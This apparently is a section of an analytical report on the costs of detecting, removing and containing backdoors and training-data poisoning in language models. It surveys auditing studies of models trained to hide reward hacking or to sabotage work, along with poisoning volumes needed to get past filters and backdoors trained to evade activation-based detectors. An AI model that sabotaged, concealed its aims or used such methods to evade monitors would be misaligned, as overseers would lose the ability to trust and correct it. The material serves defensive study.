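Comparing two models can't reveal a backdoor that both contain. If an attacker poisoned the pretraining data, every version the developer saved after that point may have the backdoor. A model from a different developer might be clean, but its weights can't be compared one for one with the suspect model's. A tester could compare the two models' answers instead, though most of the differences would be harmless.

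Hughes and colleagues tested what a defender can do with only the suspect model's weights and a description of the harm. They assumed the defender has no training data, because an attacker could delete the poisoned examples after training and an outside auditor might never see the data.

They tried thousands of tokens on the suspect models, one at a time. This often found the planted trigger, but many other tokens also made the models obey harmful requests, so the trigger didn't stand out. zxsimon's token-swapping method found general ways to break the models' safety training but never recovered the planted trigger.

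A more elaborate method recovered the trigger 42% of the time. It measured how sharply each token changed the model's reliance on the weights that carry out refusals, on the theory that a planted trigger disrupts those weights more abruptly than an ordinary trick does. Hughes and colleagues say their backdoors were crude, and they expect any defence that fails on them to fail on better backdoors.

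Hughes and colleagues also argue that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing what the attacker wanted. Jane Street's contest suggests that this claim is too strong. Entrants had no idea what the models would do, and some still found the Game of Life and the golden ratio. But the entrants had clean original models to subtract from the backdoored ones, which the defenders in Hughes and colleagues' scenario may not have.

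### Who is able to search

Auditing exercises, in which one group plants a behaviour in a model and another tries to find it, give a better idea of how much different kinds of access help. The best-known example is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a model to pursue reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training without doing what the developers wanted, and to conceal that aim. Three of the four human teams found it.

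People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but an AI auditor can start afresh every time. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a paper from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, reports that an AI agent given the same task found the hidden aim in 13% of attempts. The agent tended to fixate on its first theory. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

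That gain is smaller than it appears. If attempts were independent and someone could always recognise the right answer, four attempts would reach 43% (1 − 0.87⁴). Anthropic ran many, so either the agents kept making the same mistakes or the pooling lost some correct answers. Anthropic also developed the agent on the same model it used for the test, which may have inflated the result.

Anthropic found that tools for reading the model's activations and searching its training data were key to the agents' success. A customer who can only send prompts to an online model doesn't have these tools.

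Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, ran a larger test of how much access helps. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a quiet preference for Russia's interests, in a model with 70 billion weights. Combining two ways of teaching each behaviour with two ways of training the model not to confess gave 56 models. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses about what was wrong.

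The agent included the right answer among its guesses 35.5% of the time when it had only a chat window. The best tool, which didn't need the weights, raised this to 58.0%. It used another AI model to write the openings of many different documents, which the suspect model then continued as plain text. Tools for reading activations did worse, although some helped with particular models.

Good evidence didn't always lead to a correct answer. In one case, a tool for reading activations found features related to programming contests, which pointed towards a habit of cheating on impossible coding problems. The agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the habit.

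One planted behaviour was close to a backdoor. The model gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. An agent using the chat window rarely noticed this. When a tool made the model write the user's side of conversations, the model often invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts. These outputs revealed part of the model's training data, as did those of the models that Bullwinkel and colleagues scanned.

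Success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. The hardest group had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. Across all the tools, the agent succeeded with only 22.2% of these models, and no tool improved on the chat window by more than about two percentage points. An attacker would presumably train a model in a similar way.

The choice of behaviour also affects how easily an auditor can find it. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an AI auditor tried to identify biases planted in a set of models. It found racial bias most often, followed by gender bias and then age bias.

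Each AuditBench investigation was cheap. The agent wrote about 25,000 tokens, which would cost about 38 cents at $15 per million, though running the tools and the suspect model would add to that. But a real auditor wouldn't know which of the ten guesses was right, if any, and would have to check them all. Every model in the benchmark had a planted behaviour, so the results don't show how often the agent would report one in a clean model.

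People may still have to do the checking. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) prepared five versions of a Claude model and trained three of them to sabotage work at Anthropic. An AI auditor generated about 2,100 test conversations. A researcher then had two hours to identify the saboteurs and classified all five versions correctly.

The AI auditor's own reports and scores exposed only one of the three. It had usually marked the incriminating conversations correctly, but left them out when it summarised them along with thousands of others. Two hours of human work for five models is 24 minutes each, or $40 at an assumed $100 an hour, so the human share needn't be expensive. But the saboteurs had not been trained to hide, and some openly stated their aim in the conversations.

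An outside auditor would have struggled to identify the saboteurs, which misbehaved mainly on Anthropic's own work. Treutlein and colleagues conclude that they would be hard to distinguish from harmless models without data from that kind of work. Anthropic had the data, but an outsider might not know what the company's internal tasks look like.

Access limits removal even more strictly than it limits search, because only someone with the weights can change them.

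| Defender | What they normally hold | How they can search | What they can fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer of an online model | Prompts and answers | Test conversations | Nothing inside the model |
| Person who downloads a model | The weights, and sometimes a public original | All of the above, plus activations and comparison | Their own copy |
| Developer | The weights, saved versions and training data | All of the above, plus a search of the data | The master copy, but not copies already downloaded |

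Someone who has a model's weights may still be unable to afford to run it. Anyone could download Jane Street's large models, but running one takes far more hardware than most people own. The entrant who solved the Game of Life model by subtraction had ruled out amplification because of the cost.

The contest also shows that inserting a backdoor can be expensive. According to zxsimon, Jane Street apparently used 20,000 chip-hours to plant the three large backdoors. At $3 an hour, that is $60,000, or $20,000 per model, compared with less than $30 for the small models that Dabholkar and colleagues altered. Nobody can calculate a cost ratio for the two unsolved models because nobody outside Jane Street knows what it would take to find their triggers.

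### Ten thousand copies and one fix

Laying 10,000 mines costs far more than laying one, and clearing one leaves 9,999 in the water. A backdoored model can be copied 10,000 times at almost no extra cost to the attacker, but every copy contains the same backdoor, so a defender needs to find and remove it only once.

In the earlier example, which uses invented figures, inserting the backdoor costs $100 and clearing it costs $50,000. Spread over 10,000 copies, that is one cent per copy for the attacker and $5 for the defender. The defender still spends 500 times as much as the attacker, so the number of copies doesn't change the ratio as long as the same fix reaches them all for free.

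Copying still makes clearing easier to afford. A company with 10,000 customers could pay for a $50,000 search by adding $5 to each bill, while a company with one customer might not spend that much. The potential harm also grows with the number of copies, so a search becomes more worthwhile even though the ratio stays the same.

The ratio of removal cost to insertion cost falls if defenders can reuse their tools and attackers can't. Suppose $40,000 of the $50,000 pays for building a scanner and $10,000 for using it on one model. If the developer uses the scanner on 20 models, each with its own backdoor, the cost per model is $2,000 for building the scanner plus $10,000 for using it, or $12,000. If inserting each backdoor costs $100, the ratio is 120.

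Attackers can also reuse tools. If $80 of the $100 pays for software that works on all 20 models, each insertion costs $4 plus $20, or $24, and the ratio returns to 500. Reuse helps the defender only when it saves a larger share of the defender's costs than of the attacker's. In Jane Street's contest, a method that exposed one model often failed on the next, which suggests that such savings could be difficult to achieve.

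Downloaded copies raise the ratio. A company can replace a model on its own computers for every customer overnight, but it can't recall a file from someone else's computer. Suppose 3,000 of the 10,000 copies are downloads, and tracing the owners and persuading them to replace the file costs $20 per copy. That adds $60,000, which brings the total to $110,000 and the ratio to 1,100. If the company doesn't do this, those 3,000 copies keep the backdoor, rather like the mines that drifted away from the North Sea barrage before anyone could sweep them.

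Derived models raise the cost of clearance further. People fine-tune published models and publish the results, which others adapt again. The backdoor may survive in some of these models but not others, so someone has to check each one. Checking 200 models at $500 each would add $100,000 to the total, while the attacker pays nothing more.

| Situation | Attacker's cost | Defender's cost | Cost ratio |
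|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One model, or 10,000 copies that all receive the fix | $100 | $50,000 | 500 |
| Scanner shared among 20 models, attacker starts afresh each time (cost per model) | $100 | $12,000 | 120 |
| Scanner and attack software both shared among 20 models (cost per model) | $24 | $12,000 | 500 |
| 3,000 downloaded copies to trace | $100 | $110,000 | 1,100 |
| 3,000 downloaded copies and 200 derived models | $100 | $210,000 | 2,100 |

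The check costs $500 only if the developer has already found the trigger and shares it. If every owner of a derived model had to search for it from scratch, 200 searches at $50,000 each would cost $10 million. For an owner who kept the fine-tuning data, it is simpler to repeat the fine-tuning on the cleaned original.

Behaviour can also pass between models without anyone copying weights. Minder and colleagues examined a model that had learned a preference for cats from lists of numbers containing no reference to cats, a technique from earlier research on how models pass on traits through the data they generate. This is only one example, and a preference for cats is not a backdoor. But if backdoors can spread in the same way, a developer who trains a new model on a backdoored model's output would have to check the new model too, and download records would not show that the two were connected.

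## Is it cheaper to prevent, avoid or contain a backdoor than to clear it?

Preventing a backdoor is far cheaper than clearing it when an attacker has to swap or alter a finished model file, because checking a file costs almost nothing. Prevention is less dependable against poisoned training text, because an attacker can offset a filter that catches 99% of poisoned documents by planting 100 times as many. Containment can also be cheap. Some detectors add less than 1% to a model's running time, but they also block some ordinary requests.

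Similar choices exist for naval mines. At Hormuz, American forces struck launchers before they could fire more mines, and merchant ships used other channels while the main lanes were dangerous.

### Screening the training data

Developers already discard most of the web text they collect, but they do this to improve quality, not to find poison. Graf and colleagues found that ordinary filters kept 5.5% of pages carrying simulated poisoned comments and 7.2% of similar pages with their original comments, a difference they didn't consider significant. These filters evaluate each page as a whole and can't distinguish a visitor's comment from the main text.

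A developer can add a filter designed to find poison. If it catches a share *c* of poisoned documents and 250 have to get through, the attacker must plant:

**documents needed = 250 / (1 − *c*)**

The table also applies the formula to the 500,000 documents that Hu and colleagues used to make an agent run a command.

| Share the filter catches | To get 250 through | To get 500,000 through |
|---:|---:|---:|
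| 0% | 250 | 500,000 |
| 90% | 2,500 | 5 million |
| 99% | 25,000 | 50 million |
| 99.9% | 250,000 | 500 million |

Xu and colleagues call such a filter a "constant-factor tax" and argue that neither 2,500 nor 25,000 documents is a barrier at the scale of the web. Writing them is cheap. At $15 per million tokens, 25,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each cost $630, compared with $6.30 for 250.

The argument is weaker for more demanding attacks. An attacker who needed 50 million short documents would spend $150,000 writing them and, based on Graf and colleagues' estimate for comments, would also have to try about 38 billion pages.

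The formula assumes that the filter catches each document independently, that its catch rate stays the same however many documents arrive, and that the attacker can easily add more. In practice, documents with the same trigger resemble one another, so a filter may catch nearly all of them or nearly none. 25,000 similar documents are also easier to notice than 250. But some developers publish their filters, and an attacker who can run the developer's filter can test documents first and plant only those that pass, in which case 250 are enough again.

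Fewer than 250 poisoned documents can also be enough. In a model with 410 million weights, Xu and colleagues got attack success rates of 60% to 79% with only 50, by the most lenient of their three measures. A filter that lets 50 poisoned documents through may therefore fail to prevent a working backdoor.

### How well do filters work?

Measured detection rates for poisoned data range from zero to 100%, depending mainly on how ordinary the data looks. In *Winter Soldier* (2025), a standard quality classifier rated every poisoned text as low quality, but the researchers hadn't tried to make the texts look natural.

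*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested the opposite case, mixing 100 poisoned examples written to look like normal questions and answers with 5,040 ordinary ones from a mathematics dataset. Most filter settings found none of the poisoned examples, and the best one missed more than half.

*TraceGuard* (2026) reports much better results on data that pairs images with text. Across 19 poisoned datasets, its filter caught an average of 98.4% of the poison, while three other filters averaged 46.9%, 36.5% and 7.4%. An attacker trying to get 250 poisoned documents past a text filter would need about 15,600 if the filter matched the best of these four, and about 270 if it matched the worst.

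Filters also discard good data. The *TraceGuard* filter removed 5.4% of clean examples on average and 16.2% in the worst case. A training set of 10 trillion tokens contains about 6 billion documents of 1,680 tokens. If 250 of them were poisoned, a filter with *TraceGuard*'s average rates would remove 246 poisoned documents and about 320 million clean ones. The developer would lose the clean documents, because no one could check that many by hand.

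Filters discard good examples even if nobody has attacked the data. *GradSentry* (2026) therefore tests filters on datasets that contain no poison. In several of these datasets, two rival filters, CUBE and GraCeFul, discarded more good examples than GradSentry's own filter did.

Computing is a smaller expense. A model needs roughly a third as much computation to read a text as to train on it. A screening model with 400 million weights could read 10 trillion tokens for about $17,000, and one with 8 billion weights could do it for about $350,000. These estimates are scaled from Hu and colleagues' training run at $3 per chip-hour.

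A 99% filter would cost the developer $17,000. It would raise the attacker's writing costs by about $620 in the gibberish attack. In the command attack, it would raise them by nearly $150,000, if 500,000 documents were still enough to poison such a large training set. The developer pays for the screening only once, no matter how many attackers there are.

It may be cheaper to block a route by which poisoned text enters the training data than to search for the poison. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers strip out comments, give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, or compare copies of a page over time and flag new text from visitors. Few pages have comments, so stripping them would remove little text overall, though some of it would be useful.

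Website owners can also help by requiring logins or limiting how fast people can post. WordPress, a program for running websites, accounted for 85.2% of the pages with comments that Graf and colleagues found, so making these changes on WordPress sites would make large-scale poisoning harder.

The attacker could not use advertisements to insert a backdoor. The main public web archive saves each page before its advertisements load, so their text never reaches the training set.

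### Keeping records and signing files

Records of where each document came from are more useful after someone discovers an attack than before, because the developer can then remove everything from the same source and identify which models were trained on it. They don't show that a document is clean, since an attacker can edit a trusted website or work for a trusted supplier.

Developers can also keep earlier versions of a model. A model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so 100 saved versions need about 1.6 terabytes. Storing them would cost about $32 a month, assuming a price of two cents per gigabyte per month, while retraining the model would cost about $1 million.

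A saved earlier version of the model may even make retraining unnecessary. Xu and colleagues moved a poisoned model's weights 5% of the way back towards their values before the poisoning. The attack success rate fell from 98% to 10%, and the model's score on a general test rose slightly. This didn't fully remove the backdoor, and it works only for someone who kept the earlier weights.

Digital signatures can protect the finished model file. The developer signs a hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters the file, and users check it after downloading the model. Signing and checking take minutes at most.

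If users make this check, an attacker can't pass off an altered copy as the original. That would block one use of the backdoors that Dabholkar and colleagues inserted for less than $30 each. But a signature only shows who released a file. The attacker can still publish the copy under another name with a valid signature of their own, and a developer who unknowingly trains on poisoned text will also sign the resulting model.

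### Repeating the training to check it

An auditor can check the training itself by repeating parts of it. Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025), in *PoTS*, short for "proof of training steps", propose this procedure:

1. The trainer updates the model once and gives the auditor the weights before and after the update, along with the data and settings supposedly used.
2. The auditor starts from the same earlier weights and repeats the update, but changes only the last layer or last few layers.
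3. The auditor compares the result with the weights that the trainer reported for those layers.

The auditor accepts the update if:

**distance between the two sets of weights < *ε***

Here *ε* is the largest distance that normal variation in training should produce. A larger distance suggests that the trainer used different data or secretly trained the model further.

Seddik and colleagues tested four models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights. Repeating an update was up to three times as fast as the original training step. In most of the models, checking only the last layer exposed undeclared poison that made up 10% of a batch. One Llama model showed a clear difference only when poison made up 50% of the batch, but checking a few more layers helped.

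The method can't detect poison in the data that the trainer declares. If a trainer unknowingly collects a poisoned web page, the auditor repeats the same poisoned update and gets matching weights. The method therefore defends against a dishonest employee or contractor, but not against someone who poisons the public web.

It also requires the trainer and auditor to use identical hardware, and it works poorly with LoRA, a common way to fine-tune a model by training a small set of added weights. Seddik and colleagues didn't test it on pretraining or with very small amounts of poison, and 250 documents spread through pretraining would make up far less than 10% of each batch.

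If the threefold saving held for pretraining, checking every update in a $1 million run would cost about $330,000. Random checks would be cheaper. If the auditor checks a share *r* of updates and the trainer has secretly poisoned *k* of them, the chance of checking at least one poisoned update is:

**chance of checking a poisoned update = 1 − (1 − *r*)^*k***

Checking a random 5% of updates would cost about $17,000. The sample would include at least one poisoned update 92% of the time if there were 50 of them, but only 23% of the time if there were five. An insider would therefore do better to concentrate the poison in a few updates, although an auditor who checked one of them would recognise the larger dose more easily.

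### Detectors that run with the model

A detector can also watch for a backdoor while people use the model. In ordinary text, a language model is often unsure of the next token because several continuations are reasonable. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *ConfGuard* that when a backdoor has a fixed response, the model produces a long run of tokens with almost no uncertainty, because it saw the same response thousands of times in training.

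ConfGuard counts how many tokens in a row have a probability above 99%. It resets the count to zero when the probability drops below that, and stops the output if the count passes ten.

Wang and colleagues tried this on three models with 7 to 8 billion weights, using three datasets and five kinds of trigger. On average, ConfGuard caught 94% to 99.8% of backdoored outputs, depending on the model and dataset. It wrongly flagged 1.4% to 18.6% of clean outputs, and 4% to 6% on a dataset of general conversations.

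ConfGuard raised the average response time from 5.42 to 5.44 seconds and used no extra memory. It needs only the probability of each chosen token, so customers of an online model can use it too if the provider shares those probabilities.

However, every backdoor in the test produced a fixed sentence or piece of code, such as a web link or a command. A model that writes a different security flaw each time may never produce such a confident sequence. An attacker could also choose a harmful response of ten tokens or fewer.

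CleanGen, which Das and colleagues used to block hostile answers, replaces suspicious tokens with tokens from a second model, so it doesn't require a fixed response. In *CleanGen*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) count a token as suspicious if the suspect model gives it at least 20 times the probability that the second model does. In their tests, CleanGen reduced the success rates of five attacks from 20–77% to 0–3%. It replaced fewer than 5% of tokens in answers to ordinary requests and barely affected the models' usefulness scores, but generating each token took 1.3 times as long on average.

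Wang and colleagues measured a much longer delay with CleanGen, which raised the response time to 13.12 seconds, 2.42 times the original, and used about 7 gigabytes of extra memory. They used it as a detector by comparing its answers with the model's normal ones, which may mean they generated every answer twice. Used this way, it also gave false alarms on 54% of clean inputs in one dataset.

The second model can have its own backdoor, as long as a different attacker inserted it. When Li and colleagues tested this, attacks succeeded at most 5% of the time. But two models may have learned the same backdoor from the same web text. According to Graf and colleagues, one public archive, Common Crawl, supplies 97% of the documents in one large open training set and all of the documents in two others.

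A detector can also check a model's activations before the model writes anything. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) measures how much the activations change from each layer to the next. The system declines to answer if the pattern of changes differs too much from the pattern in 200 clean examples.

| Detector and test | What it needs | Backdoor results | False alarms or changes | Added time |
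|---|---|---|---|---:|
| ConfGuard (Wang and colleagues) | Probabilities of the chosen tokens | 94–99.8% caught | 1.4–18.6% of clean outputs flagged | 0.4% |
| CleanGen (Li and colleagues) | A second model | 0–3% of attacks succeed | Under 5% of tokens replaced | 30% |
| CleanGen as an alarm (Wang and colleagues) | A second model | 71–94% caught | 2–54% of clean inputs flagged | 142% |
| Layer changes (Min and colleagues) | Activations and 200 clean examples | 0.7–4.2% of attacks succeed | 12–16% of clean inputs refused | Under 0.1% |

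The average attack success rates with Min and colleagues' detector leave out two backdoored models that misbehaved even without the trigger. The detector let through about 77% of attacks on each. Including them raises the average from 4.2% to 9.4% for one family of models and from 1.3% to 6.8% for another.

Attackers can train a backdoor to avoid this kind of detection. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tested a model trained so that its activations looked alike with and without the trigger. Detectors that relied on activations became less accurate, but a method that didn't use them still separated the two cases perfectly.

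Added time can also be a misleading measure of cost. *Detecting Chain-of-Thought Hijacking in Backdoored Multimodal Large Reasoning Models* (2026) timed several monitors for a model that took 4.91 seconds to answer. A detector that reused the same model added 0.81 seconds and needed no extra chips. A separate monitoring model added 0.14 seconds but needed four extra chips.

False alarms may be a bigger drawback of a detector than the computing it needs. If a service handles a million requests a day and one contains a trigger, a detector with a 5% false positive rate stops about 50,000 harmless answers to catch it. This matters little if the service can send the flagged requests to another model, but more if the detector interrupts an agent halfway through a job.

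Unlike removal, containment has to continue for as long as the model is in use. Suppose clearing a model costs $50,000, as in the earlier example, and a company spends $1 million a year running it. A detector that adds 30% to running costs would cost $300,000 a year, more than the cost of clearing after two months. One that adds 0.4% would cost $4,000 a year and take more than 12 years to reach the cost of clearing. A company that spends only $10,000 a year running the model would pay $3,000 a year even for the more expensive detector, so it has less reason to pay for clearing.

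### Limiting what a model can do

Some protections work without detecting the backdoor. Hu and colleagues recommend controlling an agent's actions as well as its training data. If an agent can download only from approved addresses, a command to fetch an attacker's program fails no matter what triggered it.

Hu and colleagues consider such controls especially useful when the trigger is an ordinary string, such as a file path. Removing that string from every input would stop the backdoor but also stop the agent from doing legitimate work.

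Requiring a person to approve some commands makes an agent less convenient to use. Suppose an agent issues 1,000 commands a day and a person has to approve 2% of them, at one minute each. That takes 20 minutes a day, which costs about $12,000 a year at $100 an hour. People may also start approving commands without reading them.

Limits on a model's actions don't prevent harm from the text it writes. A model with no internet access can still write a biased summary or insecure code that someone later runs. Microsoft therefore recommends combining a secure development process with testing before release and monitoring afterwards, and describes its own scanner as one part of such a defence.

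### Rejecting a model on suspicion

The best-known refusals of 2025 involved DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, and had more to do with data and foreign influence than with backdoors. Australia banned DeepSeek's products from government devices in February, citing the data they collected and the Chinese government's possible access to it. In May, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a US Senate hearing that Microsoft barred employees from using DeepSeek's app because of concerns about data and propaganda. Microsoft still offered DeepSeek's R1 model on its own cloud service. Hosting the model there kept customers' data away from DeepSeek but wouldn't have removed a backdoor from the weights.

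Later testing by the security company CrowdStrike, reported in November 2025, found something that looked more like hidden behaviour. R1 wrote code with serious flaws in 19% of tests without politically sensitive wording, and in 27.2% when the prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had deliberately trained the model to do this, and suggested that it might be a side effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules. The result is a good reason for caution with R1's code, but it doesn't show that anyone planted a backdoor.

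Suspicion of a backdoor can cost money even if there is none, as fear of mines does at sea. A user can decide whether to switch models by comparing the cost of switching with the expected loss from staying. Suppose switching costs $20,000 and a working backdoor would cause $5 million of damage. If the chance of a backdoor is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $5,000 and the user should stay. If the chance is 1 in 10, the expected loss is $500,000 and the user should switch. The user should switch even if a clean scan then reduced the chance to 1 in 90, because the expected loss would still be about $56,000.

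Even a false claim of a backdoor could therefore drive users away, but each user loses at most the time and money it takes to switch to another model. For someone who uses an online chatbot, that may be close to nothing. A company that has built software around a model has to rewrite its prompts and test everything again. If it has fine-tuned the model, it also has to fine-tune the replacement, which is much easier if it kept the training data.

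Switching to another model works best when the suspected backdoor is specific to one supplier or one altered file. If the backdoor came from poisoned web text, the replacement may have learned it from the same pages.
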